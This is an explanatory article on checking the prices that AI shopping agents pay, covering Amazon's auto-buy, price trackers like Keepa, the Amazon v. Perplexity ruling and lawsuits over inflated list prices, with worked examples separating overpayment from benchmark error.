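# Checking the price of an AI agent's purchases after the fact

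## What an after-the-fact price check compares

A purchasing agent is software that chooses and buys goods or services for a user, with or without a final confirmation. An after-the-fact price check compares what the agent paid with what the same thing cost earlier, later, at another shop, or for another customer. People have long checked their own shopping this way, but they have less to go on when an agent buys for them, because the agent looked at the alternatives and they may have seen only the one it picked.

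Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a particular model of coffee grinder, new, for delivery within the week. The agent buys one from an online shop for $92, including shipping and tax. The next morning the user finds the same grinder at another shop for $99 on the same terms, and wonders whether the agent paid too much. The $99 price suggests that the agent did well, but whether it did depends on the lowest price at which that user could have bought that grinder at the moment the agent paid. The user has not seen that price and probably can no longer find it out.

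### Purchasing agents in late 2026

AI developers run some of these agents and retailers run others. On November 13, 2026, OpenAI gave its agents a way to pay. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agent never gets the user's actual card details, and every purchase requires a security check. The service began with US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, who use it through personal agents called dots. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items, sees the total, picks a card and approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. The approval step shows the user the total price but not what else was on offer.

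Meta's assistant, Muse, is free to use, and Meta hopes to cover its running costs with fees on the purchases Muse makes, according to Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). Muse and rivals such as Instinct and Grok Bot pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Konrad's *Data* (2026) reports about 70 agents on Link in September 2026 and about 200 by mid-October. Amazon's assistant, Alexa for Shopping, can automatically buy a product once it reaches a target price, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping*.

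Shops differ in how much access they give other companies' agents, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) described in October. The shopping channel QVC lets outside agents complete purchases, while Amazon blocks them. The fashion group Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout. When a shopper picks a Walmart item inside Google's Gemini assistant, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket.

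The agents are still unreliable, and people don't use them much. Wahba (2026) reported in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that the card company Visa tested 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase that met the shopper's needs, or at least in a suitable suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work for gaming. Wahba also cited a finding that 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them, although 54% had used AI for some shopping task.

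Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to Landymore. It had processed $40 billion in total payments over the same period a year earlier, so the agents' share was roughly one dollar in 2,000. Stripe's head of economic research called agent buying a "three-month-old technology" and said that customers seemed to be coming back. The count covers only one payment company and would not include purchases Amazon's assistant made on Amazon.

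### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's refusal to admit outside agents matters for price comparisons because an agent that cannot shop there may miss the lowest price available to its user. About 61 million US consumers start their shopping research with AI, PYMNTS reported, yet 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases were completed on Amazon's own website.

The refusal led to a lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop inside the user's own Amazon account. In a cease-and-desist letter of October 31, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had agreed to keep agents out of the Amazon store until the companies settled on terms, and had then sent them in without notice. Amazon sued days later, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud and of disguising Comet as an ordinary Chrome browser. According to Payments Dive, Amazon also alleged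 in the complaint that Perplexity does not allow users to shop for the best prices.

On March 9, 2026, a federal district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending the outcome of the case. The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, put it on hold that month while it considered Perplexity's appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The appeals court vacated the injunction on August 4.

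The decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when an agent shops, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The judges therefore held that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the help of a tool, and that Amazon was unlikely to win under either the federal anti-hacking statute or its California counterpart.

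The judges also considered Amazon's claim that it would suffer irreparable harm because the assistant might not select the best price or product for a user. They found the evidence for this comparatively weak and abstract. Even a very large retailer with its own records of every sale offered little evidence that someone else's agent shops badly, though this doesn't settle whether the assistant finds good prices.

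Amazon then asked the full court to rehear the case, but the court refused on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Comet may keep shopping on Amazon for now, while the lawsuit continues. The ruling covers only the two anti-hacking statutes, so Amazon can still argue that Perplexity broke its terms of service or committed some other civil wrong. The outcome could also differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers contact the shop directly.

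### Prices that change and prices that differ

Price checks are complicated because sellers now have several ways of charging more than one price for an item or changing its price often. People often confuse these practices. Maryland's 2026 law against pricing based on personal data, for instance, calls it "dynamic pricing", which is a different practice. *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (Geoghegan, McBrien and colleagues, 2026) is a glossary written for two US consumer and privacy groups, partly to clear up this confusion. The first two definitions below largely follow it.

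Dynamic pricing means changing a price for everyone as demand, stock or rivals' prices change. For example, a car park might reset the price of the same space every four hours.

Personalized pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, means using data about a person or group to set a price or discount for them. Geoghegan and colleagues give the example of a test-preparation company that charges more in ZIP codes where most residents are Asian because it expects that people there will pay more. A seller can also personalize prices without varying the base price, by raising it for everyone and then giving discounts of different sizes, so that two customers who see the same sticker price pay different amounts.

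In a price test, a seller shows different shoppers different prices at the same time, often at random, to learn how they respond. The grocery delivery company Instacart ran such tests until reporters and consumer groups exposed them. Instacart denied that the tests were surveillance pricing. Randomized tests do differ from surveillance pricing, since a shopper pays more because of the group the software happened to put them in, regardless of what the seller knows about them.

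| Practice | What the price depends on | Two shoppers looking at the same moment |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic pricing | Demand, stock, rivals' prices | See the same price |
| Personalized pricing | Data about the person or group | May see different prices, which follow from the data |
| Price test | The group the seller put the shopper in | May see different prices, unrelated to who they are if the grouping is random |

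The table describes each practice on its own, but Geoghegan and colleagues point out that businesses combine them, so a single price can reflect several at once. Dynamic pricing can also use some personal data. An outsider often can't tell which practice produced a given price difference. When Consumer Reports, a US product-testing organization, had dozens of people request the same ride within seconds of each other, Uber and Lyft showed them different base rates and discounts. Geoghegan and colleagues consider this consistent with personalized pricing, while the two companies say market conditions explain it.

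It is also unclear how common personalized pricing is. The best evidence comes from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which in 2024 required seven pricing vendors to disclose their clients, a total of 250 companies. The client lists show who bought the software, but not how much it changed any shopper's price. Even the possibility of personalized pricing complicates checking a single purchase, since the price the user sees the next day may differ from the one the agent saw because of the hour, the account, or a test that neither of them knew about.

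### The measured gap and its two parts

Some notation makes the trouble easier to keep track of. Let p be the price paid, the full amount the user had to pay for the agent's purchase. Let p* be the counterfactual price: the lowest price at which the same user could have bought the same item on the same terms at the same moment. Nobody usually observes p*, so the person doing the check uses a benchmark price, b, which is some price they can observe, such as a past price or another shop's. The check then gives the measured gap, p - b. Adding and subtracting p* splits the gap in two:

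p - b = (p - p*) + (p* - b)

An after-the-fact price check reports only the total difference between the price the agent paid and the benchmark. That difference is the sum of the overpayment, which is the price paid minus the counterfactual price, and the benchmark error, which is the counterfactual price minus the benchmark. The agent does not cause the benchmark error.

In the case of the coffee grinder, p is $92 and b is $99. Suppose that the shop the agent used had an $11 coupon, open to this user at the time, and that the agent failed to apply it. Then p* is $81, provided nobody was selling for less, and the sum reads:

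92 - 99 = (92 - 81) + (81 - 99)

-7 = 11 - 18

The agent wasted $11, but the benchmark was $18 too high. The user therefore sees a gap of minus $7 and concludes that the agent saved $7.

The overpayment, p − p*, can never be negative, because the user bought at p, and p* is the lowest price at which the user could have bought. So if an agent pays less than the benchmark b, the benchmark must be above p* by at least the apparent saving, b − p. This saving may still be worth having if the user would otherwise have paid b. But it doesn't show that the agent found the lowest price, and a large saving is evidence of a large benchmark error.

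A positive gap is more informative if there is a limit on how wrong the benchmark can be. Suppose the user has good reason to think that b is within $5 of p*. A measured gap of $13 then means an overpayment of between $8 and $18, and the agent's purchase needs explaining. A gap of $3 could mean anything from no overpayment to one of $8. Most of the work in a useful price check therefore goes into reducing the possible error in the benchmark.

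The first term, the overpayment, is the only part of the gap that can be the agent's fault, but it isn't always. If the lowest price was at a shop that blocks agents, the difference counts as overpayment however well the agent searched, because the user could have bought there in person. The user may also have told the agent to use one particular shop. The overpayment leaves out any loss from buying on the wrong day, because p* is the lowest price at the moment of purchase. If an agent pays the lowest price on Monday for something it had good reason to expect would be cheaper on Tuesday, the overpayment is zero.

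Benchmark error has five sources in the cases that follow:

- time, when the benchmark comes from a different moment;
- person, when it comes from a different buyer;
- cost items left out, such as fees or shipping that only one of the two prices includes;
- a benchmark that is not independent, because someone with a stake in the comparison set it or chose it;
- differences in the product itself.

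Several of these can affect the same comparison, and they can push the benchmark in opposite directions, so it may be close to p* by luck and far off the next time someone uses it.

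## An automatic Amazon purchase checked against Keepa and CamelCamelCamel

Amazon's assistant can automatically buy an item when its price reaches a target, a feature Amazon calls Auto Buy. After the purchase, the user can look up the item's past prices on Amazon's own chart or on one from an outside tracker such as Keepa or CamelCamelCamel.

Suppose a kitchen scale usually costs $35 on Amazon, and in September a user tells the assistant to buy it at $25 or less. One afternoon in November, the price drops to $24 and Amazon places the order. That evening, the user opens a price chart and sees that the scale has not been cheaper in the past 90 days. The user may still have been able to pay less that afternoon, because some discounts never appear on these charts.

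### How auto-buy works

In November 2025, ahead of Black Friday, Amazon added auto-buy to its Rufus assistant, which it renamed Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. According to Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you*, the shopper opens a product page, asks the assistant to buy the item at a certain price or discount, and ticks a box to confirm. Amazon then checks the price every 30 minutes, whether or not the shopper is logged in.

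When the price reaches the target, Amazon charges the user's default payment method, ships to the default address and sends a notification. The user has 24 hours to cancel for free. A request stays active for six months unless the user withdraws it, so an order can go through after the user has forgotten about the item.

*Alexa for Shopping can now auto-buy items when prices drop* (Volvoikar, 2026) explains that the feature is open only to members of Prime, Amazon's paid membership program, and covers only items that ship from Amazon's warehouses. A user of the bargain forum Slickdeals listed further limits: one unit per item, one active request per item and 200 active requests in total (Cobalt_Blue_FF, 2026, *Amazon*).

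Because of the warehouse rule, auto-buy ignores an offer from a seller who ships from its own premises, even if the scale is $22 with free delivery on the same terms. The other $2 then counts as overpayment in a price check, although the agent stayed within its rules.

Reaching the target price also doesn't show that the purchase was a good deal. A writer in ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts* uses auto-buy for detergent, pet food and razor refills, and reports "always getting a deal". But the agent guarantees only a price at or below the user's target. Someone who sets a target of $34 for a $35 scale will probably get an order quickly and save almost nothing.

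### Whether coupons apply

Many Amazon coupons take effect only if the shopper clicks a box to "clip" them. The University of Utah's *Why you have to click that box to use Amazon coupons* (2022) describes this extra step as a big moneymaker for Amazon. An agent that orders without clipping the coupon pays more than a person who clips it.

Two reports suggest that auto-buy does this. Doctor of Credit's *Amazon Launches Auto Buy Feature (Auto Buy When Item Hits Set Price)* says that buyers cannot use coupons or promotional discounts with it, and Cobalt_Blue_FF gives the same rule in nearly the same words. Because the wording is so similar, the reports may not be independent. Both may have drawn on Amazon's Auto Buy FAQ, which Volvoikar cites for the cancellation window, or one may have copied the other.

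Amazon's general pages don't explain how auto-buy handles coupons. Its description of auto-buy covers payment, delivery and cancellation but not coupons, and the auto-buy entry in its October 2026 overview of the assistant doesn't mention them either. The help pages on deal notifications and on shopping with Alexa+ don't discuss auto-buy. Amazon's *Redeem Promotional Codes and Courtesy Credits* tells shoppers to add an item to the cart and proceed to checkout, where any available credit appears in the order total, but auto-buy users never go through that checkout.

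The reported rule is therefore plausible, and it fits how coupons work elsewhere on the site. Doctor of Credit also had little reason to invent a drawback, since it used an affiliate link to the feature, which pays a commission when readers buy. But Amazon's pages don't confirm the rule, and Amazon could have changed it since January. A user can check a particular order by looking for the discount in the order summary.

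If auto-buy ignores coupons, it may also miss purchases the user wanted. A 30% coupon would bring the $35 scale down to $24.50, below the $25 target. If the agent compares the target with the listed price, it won't buy the scale. Checking completed orders can't reveal this mistake because no order was placed.

### How the trackers collect prices

CamelCamelCamel is a free website that charts Amazon's own price for a product alongside the lowest new and used prices from other sellers. Keepa offers more detailed charts and, by its own count, covers over 6 billion Amazon products. Its servers collect and store prices from Amazon, and its browser extension shows the price history on Amazon's product pages.

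Keepa also supplies its data to companies that make software for Amazon sellers. One of them, Seller Assistant, has republished Keepa's technical documentation as *Get Keepa product*. When a program requests data on a product, Keepa by default takes a new reading if its last one is more than an hour old. The program can also request a live reading or accept an older one. Keepa may go longer between readings for products that nobody requests.

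The documentation warns that Keepa updates offers from individual sellers "independently, irregularly, and not as often as all other product data". This data includes Prime-only prices and prices with shipping, which both matter to auto-buy users. Keepa also adds a point to a price series only when the price changes, so a flat line might mean that Keepa checked 50 times and found the same price, or that it hardly checked at all.

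A Keepa chart can show several prices for one product, and the choice between them affects the result of the check. The documentation includes a sample record for the board game Catan, last updated in January 2025.

| Price series | What it records | Catan |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Amazon's own price, without shipping | $25.00 |
| New | Lowest new price from any seller, including Amazon, without shipping | $25.00 |
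| Buy Box | The offer Amazon features on the product page, with shipping | $25.00 |
| New, fulfilled by Amazon | Lowest new offer from another seller that ships from Amazon's warehouses | $33.67 |
| New, fulfilled by the seller | Lowest new offer from a seller that ships the item itself, with shipping | $46.47 |
| Prime exclusive | A discounted price only Prime members can get | None |
| List price | The reference price on the product page | $54.99 |

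Amazon's own offer was on back-order at the time. Someone willing to wait could have paid $25, but a buyer who needed the game that week might have had to pay $33.67. The right line on the chart to compare the purchase with therefore depends on how soon the user needed delivery.

The result also depends on the comparison period. Amazon's average price for Catan was $34.25 over the previous 90 days and $40.75 over the previous year, so the same $25 was either 27% or 39% below average. An all-time low would be a poor benchmark here. Keepa's lowest recorded new price for Catan is one cent, from March 2017, which was presumably a mistake or an offer with a large shipping charge. Amazon's own lowest price was $21, in December 2019.

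### What a price chart leaves out

Keepa collects some coupons, but it stores them separately from prices. According to keepaapi's *keepa.models.backend.Product*, a reference page that a Python library generates from Keepa's data format, Keepa began keeping coupon histories only in June 2024. It updates a coupon only when someone requests the product's current offers. Its data on other promotions covers only Amazon's own promotions on the US site and is occasionally incomplete.

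In the Catan record, Keepa logged a $4.61 coupon on December 14, 2024, and recorded about seven hours later that it was gone. Amazon's own price stayed between $25.00 and $26.79 over the 30 days the record covers. The coupon was worth more than twice that $1.79 range, so a user looking only at the price line would have missed the best time to buy.

Discounts for particular customers are even harder to track. Amazon advertises personalized offers based on a shopper's browsing, cart and wish list, and its customer service staff can add credits to an individual account. A tracker that collects prices from its own servers cannot see what the user's account would have received. These discounts fall under the "person" source of benchmark error, which checking the public price more often would not reduce.

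A tracker can also miss a short price drop that falls between two readings. Suppose it reads the price every T hours, at times unrelated to the sale, and the sale lasts d hours. If d is less than T, the chance that the tracker records the sale price is d/T. Amazon's Lightning Deals run for 4 to 12 hours. Hourly readings would catch a four-hour deal, but daily readings would catch it only one time in six. Keepa has a separate series for Lightning Deals, which helps when it has a recent reading.

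The agent and the tracker check prices at different times, so their records may differ. If a price drops for 20 minutes, an agent that checks every 30 minutes has a two-in-three chance of detecting the drop, while a tracker that checks hourly has a one-in-three chance. Auto-buy could therefore buy an item at $24 even though the tracker's chart never shows a price below $30.

Keepa has little or nothing to plot for some products. According to Seller Assistant's copy of the documentation, Keepa has no marketplace offers for e-books or downloads, no offer data for Amazon's Fresh groceries, and only basic information for products from Amazon Haul, its low-price store. Some other products have no accessible prices. A gap in the line is also ambiguous, since Keepa records the same value for an item that is out of stock and for one whose price Amazon hides because the manufacturer restricts advertised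 prices. A separate field distinguishes the two, but a user looking at the chart may not know to check it.

Missing discounts generally make the benchmark too high, so the agent looks better than it was. Other faults in the data have the opposite effect. For example, if the chart uses another seller's price and leaves out shipping, the benchmark may be lower than anything the user could have paid, and the agent will seem to have overpaid.

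An Amazon price history also doesn't include what other shops charged. Keepa collects some eBay prices, but it advises users in its documentation not to rely on them because eBay listings often carry the wrong product code. In the Catan record, the lowest eBay price for a new copy was $15.99, which could have been a bargain or the price of a different product.

Amazon's assistant, Rufus, doesn't fill this gap. It shows products from other stores, but Amazon describes these as products it doesn't currently sell, so they provide no second price for the scale. James, writing for the coupon site The Krazy Coupon Lady, asked Rufus about less obvious discounts on an Apple laptop, including student discounts. Rufus suggested a student Prime membership and didn't mention Apple's student prices. The omission cost James nothing, since both shops charged $799 and Amazon allowed 30 days for returns,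 compared with Apple's 14. But James had to look up Apple's price separately to find this out.

### The lowest price in 90 days, with an unused coupon

ConsumerAffairs' *How to coupon at Amazon* gives an example with a regular price of $35, a Lightning Deal at $24 and a 20% off coupon, for a final price of $19.20. Suppose the user's kitchen scale had the same price and discounts that afternoon, but auto-buy ordered it at $24 without clipping the coupon. Suppose also that shipping was free, no other seller had a lower price, and the lowest price in the previous 90 days was $27. All prices exclude tax.

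The price paid is $24, the benchmark is the earlier low of $27, and the counterfactual price is $19.20, the price with the coupon clipped. The measured gap splits into overpayment and benchmark error as before:

24 - 27 = (24 - 19.20) + (19.20 - 27)

-3 = 4.80 - 7.80

The user paid $24, which was $4.80 (25%) more than a manual purchase would have cost. The purchase still appears to beat the previous low by $3, because the chart correctly shows $24 as the lowest listed price in 90 days. Keepa might have recorded the coupon if someone had requested current offers during the deal, but its price line would still show $24.

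The user may be able to recover the difference within the 24-hour cancellation window. If the deal and coupon are both still available, the user can place a manual order at $19.20 and then cancel the automatic one. Placing the new order first is safer because the Lightning Deal may end well before the cancellation window does. Once the price returns to $35, the coupon brings it down only to $28, so the user does better to keep the $24 order.

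The user can only make this check if they know about the coupon in time. By the next week, it may no longer appear on the product page or the chart. A screenshot of the page at the moment of purchase would have recorded it, but auto-buy is designed to work without the user present.

### Who controls the evidence

Keepa and CamelCamelCamel are separate companies from Amazon, but they depend on it for their data and some of their income. They earn affiliate commission when a user follows one of their links and buys something on Amazon. This gives them a reason to encourage purchases there, though it doesn't show that they alter the prices they report. A tracker that published false histories would also risk losing users, who could compare it with a rival.

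Many shopping tools also depended on Amazon more directly, for access to its data. They used its Product Advertising API, which let other companies' software request product information. Amazon's *Determining Price, Merchant, Condition and Delivery Information* explains how developers could use it to retrieve details of individual offers. In 2026 Amazon replaced this interface with the Creators API. Amazon's *PA-API 5 Deprecation Notice* warns that software that still calls the old interface gets an error message and no data.

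The replacement is also meant for publishers, influencers and affiliate partners, so outsiders can still access Amazon's catalog, but developers had to rewrite their software to meet Amazon's requirements. It is unclear how much Keepa and CamelCamelCamel relied on the old interface, or whether the change left gaps in their charts. Their method of collecting prices may also have changed, which could affect comparisons between prices from before and after the switch.

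Amazon has expanded its own price history for hundreds of millions of products, from 30 and 90 days in late 2025 to a full year in 2026. A link to it is beside the price on the product page, and shoppers can also ask the assistant whether an item was cheaper last Black Friday. Amazon offers the feature in nine countries and says more than 100 million customers used it in 2026.

There is a good case for this feature because it reaches people who would never install a browser extension, and they see it before they buy. Amazon also knows the prices it displayed and doesn't have to reconstruct them from periodic readings, so its history could be more accurate than a tracker's, especially for short sales. Volvoikar expects the year-long view to help shoppers spot a "deal" that only returns an artificially raised price to its regular level.

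Amazon now supplies both the purchasing agent and a price history for judging its purchases. It chooses which products have a history, how far back the history goes and which offer the chart tracks. Amazon didn't specify in its announcement of the year-long history whether the chart includes Prime-only prices or subtracts coupons. A seller could use choices like these to make its agent look better without falsifying any prices.

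Amazon also has information about competitors that the price history doesn't include. Keepa's records contain a "competitive price threshold", which Seller Assistant's documentation describes as a price based on what other retailers charge. Amazon may deny the Buy Box to a seller who charges more than this. For Catan the threshold was $25.00, the same as Amazon's price. An auto-buy user would learn more about the alternatives from this comparison than from another year of Amazon prices.

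Outside trackers still provide a check on Amazon's chart. If Keepa recorded $22 on a day when Amazon's history shows $30, one of them is wrong or they are tracking different offers, and the user can ask Amazon about that specific difference. Agreement between the charts is weaker evidence than it seems, because both cover only prices on Amazon and can leave out the same coupon and the same lower price at another shop.

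Some shoppers worry that auto-buy could eventually make public price histories less useful. Doctor of Credit suggests that Amazon could let merchants offer a discount only to people with auto-buy requests, without lowering the price on the product page. A Slickdeals commenter imagined Amazon dropping a price for an instant to fill an order, then raising it again. Neither offers evidence that this happens. But auto-buy users tell Amazon the most they are willing to pay, and a seller could use that information to avoid offering them a lower price. The public price on a chart would then differ from the price offered to those users, and an outside tracker could not record the difference.

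## Amazon's Prime Day list prices and the savings an agent reports

An agent that reports "you saved $48" has subtracted the price paid from a reference price, the "was", "list" or "usual" price that a seller uses to calculate a saving. The reference price often comes from the shop, though a user may assume that the $48 is the result of a price check. A higher reference price makes both the deal and the agent look better. A lawsuit over Amazon's July 2025 Prime Day sale contains several examples of how far a list price can be from what Amazon usually charged.

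### Armstrong v. Amazon

On September 22, 2025, two Prime members, Cathy Armstrong of California and Oluwa Fosudo of Maryland, sued Amazon in a federal court in Washington state. They want to represent everyone in the US who bought a Prime Day item at a percentage off a struck-through price that Amazon had not charged in the previous 90 days. Their lawyers call these list prices "fictional" (Wyatt, Aizpuru, Persinger and colleagues, 2025, *Class Action Complaint*). Amazon declined to comment to CBS News (*Amazon Prime Day is "rife with fake sales," lawsuit alleges*).

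Two of the examples are headphones. Amazon advertised the first pair at 44% off a list price of $179.95, or about $101. The lawyers allege that the list price had previously ranged from $130 to $160, which would make the discount 22% to 37%. The second pair, made by Skullcandy, cost $75.99, or 44% off $134.99. The lawyers allege that Amazon had never charged more than $110 for it in the previous 90 days and had sold it at the Prime Day price for most of March and April.

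Armstrong, one of the plaintiffs, paid $79.99 for a cordless vacuum that Amazon advertised at 60% off $199.99. A week later Amazon was selling it for the same price but advertising it at 20% off $99.99, so the advertised saving had dropped from $120 to $20. Fosudo, another plaintiff, paid $39.91 for a supplement that Amazon advertised at 12% off $44.99. The lawyers put the supplement's average price at $33.32, which means Fosudo paid about 20% more than average.

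The lawyers' arithmetic isn't always reliable. They write that Amazon owes each buyer of a children's chef costume "around $10", but by their own figures the shortfall is less than $3.

Amazon defines "List Price" behind a small information button beside the price. As the lawyers quote the definition, Amazon shows a list price if customers bought the product on Amazon at or above that price "in at least the past 90 days". They leave out that the full definition also counts offers from other retailers, so a list price that Amazon never charged could qualify if another shop charged it. The definition doesn't mention a minimum number of sales or days, so a single sale might be enough. The lawyers allege that Amazon sometimes raises a price for as little as one day to make the list price literally true, though they don't name a product.

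In March 2021 a California court ordered Amazon not to advertise false or misleading reference prices, but the order expired in April 2024, more than a year before the sale at issue in the lawsuit.

No court had ruled on the allegations when the judge paused the case on October 10, 2025. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting Stipulated Motion to Stay Proceedings* (2025) pauses it until the Ninth Circuit decides a similar case about the clothing chain Aéropostale. In April 2026, Washington's Supreme Court answered the main legal question in the Aéropostale case in the retailer's favor. It is unclear whether the pause in the Amazon case has ended since.

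### Ever charged or usually charged

The consumer site Mouse Print looked up the Skullcandy headphones on the price tracker CamelCamelCamel and reported in *Amazon Sued Over Fake Sale Markdowns* that they were on offer at $134.99 on about 10 separate days in the first half of 2025. If the tracker is right, the lawyers were wrong to write that nobody could ever have bought them on Amazon at that price.

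The lawyers' narrower claim, that the price never went above $110 in the 90 days before the sale, could still be true. They recorded the Prime Day price on July 10, so the 90 days began on April 11. Mouse Print doesn't give the dates of the 10 days. If they all came before April 11, Amazon would need another retailer's price to meet its own test. If some came later, the lawyers are wrong about the 90 days too. Trackers record offers, while Amazon's definition refers to purchases, and only Amazon has the sales records.

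Whatever the dates, 10 days is about 6% of the first half of the year, so the product had been offered at $134.99, but that was not its usual price. A shopper who sees $134.99 crossed out probably wants to know whether it was the usual price, because that suggests what they would pay if they waited.

In *Lawsuit alleges Prime Day is a fraud*, the newsletter Popular Information, which had criticized Prime Day before the lawsuit, identified two products with very recent list prices. The first is a Ninja air fryer at $119.99, which Amazon described as 33% off $179.99. CamelCamelCamel had no record of the $179.99 price until just before Prime Day, and the air fryer had been available for $119.99 or less in every month since the previous November. Macy's, Best Buy, Kohl's and Wayfair were also selling it for $119.99.

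The second is a Dyson vacuum that Amazon discounted by 37% in its October sale, from $629.99 to about $397. Amazon had never sold it for $629.99 until that September. It was available for less than $500 in most months, and had cost $349.99 the previous Christmas. A buyer in October could truthfully say that the vacuum cost $233 less than it had in September and $47 more than it had at Christmas.

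### One purchase and four savings

The choice of reference price can change the size of a saving even when nobody disputes the price history. One product in the lawsuit is a children's tablet that Amazon sold for $72.18, 40% off a list price of $119.99. The lawyers allege that it had cost between $50 and $85 over the previous 90 days, with a median of about $72. They don't give daily prices, so suppose it cost $50 for 10 days, $72 for 50 days, $68 for 10 days and $85 for the last 20 days, which fits those figures. Suppose also that the list price is $120 and an agent buys the tablet for $72.

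If p is the price paid and r is the reference price, the percentage saving is (r - p)/r.

| Reference price | Amount | Saving | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $120 | $48 | 40% |
| Price the day before | $85 | $13 | 15% |
| Median over the previous 90 days | $72 | $0 | 0% |
| Lowest price in the previous 30 days | $68 | -$4 | -6% |

Depending on the reference price, the agent could report anything from a 40% saving to a 6% loss with correct arithmetic. The most suitable reference price depends on what the user would have done without the agent. Someone who was about to buy the tablet the day before saved $13. Someone with no deadline would probably have paid close to the median. The $48 saving applies only to someone who would have paid $120, a price the shop never charged in this history.

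As with the kitchen scale's unused coupon, none of the four figures would reveal a discount that the agent missed.

An agent could make its report more useful by stating the reference price and how often the shop charged it. For example, it could write, "You paid $72, the usual price over the past 90 days. The shop did not charge its $120 list price in that time." This takes only one extra lookup when a price history is available.

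A misleading reference price can also cause a purchase. Auto-buy users can set a target discount, but it is unclear which price Amazon measures the discount from. If Amazon uses the list price, a request to buy Armstrong's vacuum at 50% off would have gone through on Prime Day, when the claimed discount was 60%, but not a week later, when it was 20%, even though the vacuum cost $79.99 both times. A target price in dollars avoids this problem.

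It is also unclear how often AI assistants repeat a shop's discount claims without checking them. EcomCrew, a trade blog for Amazon sellers, says in *Amazon's Rufus Can Now Buy Things for You* that the assistant can compare a "sale" badge with a year of price history and may advise shoppers to wait for a better price. EcomCrew was advising sellers on what to expect, though, and didn't test this on a sample of products. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in 2026 that other companies' shopping agents often get prices wrong, but Amazon competes with those agents.

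A researcher could test this fairly easily by picking products whose list price the shop had rarely charged, asking several assistants whether each was a good deal, and counting how many gave the advertised discount as the reason.

### The 20% average saving

EcomCrew reports that auto-buy customers save an average of 20% per purchase, but it doesn't explain where the figure comes from or which reference price it uses. If the reference is the list price, some of the saving could be no more real than the 60% saving on Armstrong's vacuum.

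The price on the day the customer made the request would be a better reference, since many customers might otherwise have bought the item then. But people may be more likely to ask for an alert or an automatic purchase when the price is unusually high. Suppose a kettle normally costs $28 but is $35 on the day someone asks for it at 20% off. If the agent buys it when the price returns to $28, it would report a 20% saving even though the customer paid the usual price.

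The customer's target also affects the average. If a customer asks for 20% off, any automatic purchase will show a saving of at least 20% from whichever price the target is measured against. A high average could therefore just mean that customers set ambitious targets.

The average saving per purchase also leaves out everyone whose order never went through. Suppose 100 people see an item at $50 and ask the agent to buy it if the price drops to $40. The price drops in time for 30 of them. The other 70 get tired of waiting and pay $50. The average saving per automatic purchase is 20%, but across all 100 people it is 6%. It would be lower if the price rose while some of them were waiting.

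EcomCrew takes the 20% as a sign that the customers are bargain hunters willing to wait. Such people would have caught some of the sales without an agent. Auto-buy may still be worthwhile for them, because it saves them from checking prices and can catch a sale that lasts an hour. Amazon could measure the feature's effect on what people pay by offering it to a random half of the customers watching an item, then comparing what the two halves paid, including those who bought by hand.

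### False savings without overpayment

A seller can advertise a false discount and still charge a fair price. The Washington Supreme Court relied on this distinction in the Aéropostale case that delayed the Amazon lawsuit. Shawnna Montes bought leggings for $6 on Aéropostale's website, which showed a crossed-out price of $12.50. According to Montes, Aéropostale had charged $12.50 on only one day in the previous six months, three days before the purchase.

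Washington's consumer protection law allows private lawsuits only for economic losses. Montes had accepted that the leggings were worth between $5 and $6. In *Montes v. SPARC Group LLC*, Gordon McCloud (2026) wrote for the majority that a buyer who gets the product they wanted at the agreed price has not suffered such a loss just because the seller misrepresented the price history. The vote was six to three, according to Perkins Coie's *Reference Pricing Not Actionable Under Washington Law Per State Supreme Court Decision*.

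The website's claimed saving of $6.50 was false, but a price check might have shown no overpayment. Montes also argued that fake discounts increase demand, which lets the company charge everyone more. The court rejected this as a legal injury, but it could still happen. A price check would miss it, because the lowest price available to the user would already include the increase.

In a 1988 simulated shopping study, Urbany, Bearden and Weilbaker found that even an exaggerated reference price raised people's estimates of a store's regular price and made the offer seem better value. This supports part of Montes's argument, but a better impression of an offer doesn't show how much more a shop can charge. Some shoppers say they ignore the crossed-out price and ask only whether the current one is worth paying. A purchasing agent could also ignore list prices and compare current offers.

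The ruling makes the Amazon case harder to win. Amazon's conditions of use apply Washington law to customers everywhere, including Californians such as Armstrong. *Washington Supreme Court rejects private standing for discount misrepresentations* (Tushnet, 2026) notes that California law differs on standing. Armstrong and Fosudo also accuse Amazon of breach of contract and unjust enrichment, claims the Washington court was not asked to consider. Washington's attorney general can still sue over false discounts without proving that anyone lost money.

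### Legal tests for a genuine discount

The Federal Trade Commission's guides on deceptive pricing are the main US standard. Under the guides, a former price counts as genuine if the seller regularly offered the product at that price for "a reasonably substantial period of time", but no number of days is specified. For a manufacturer's list price, the test is whether shops in the area make substantial sales at that price. The guides are advice on how to follow the law, and a shop can argue about what counts as "substantial".

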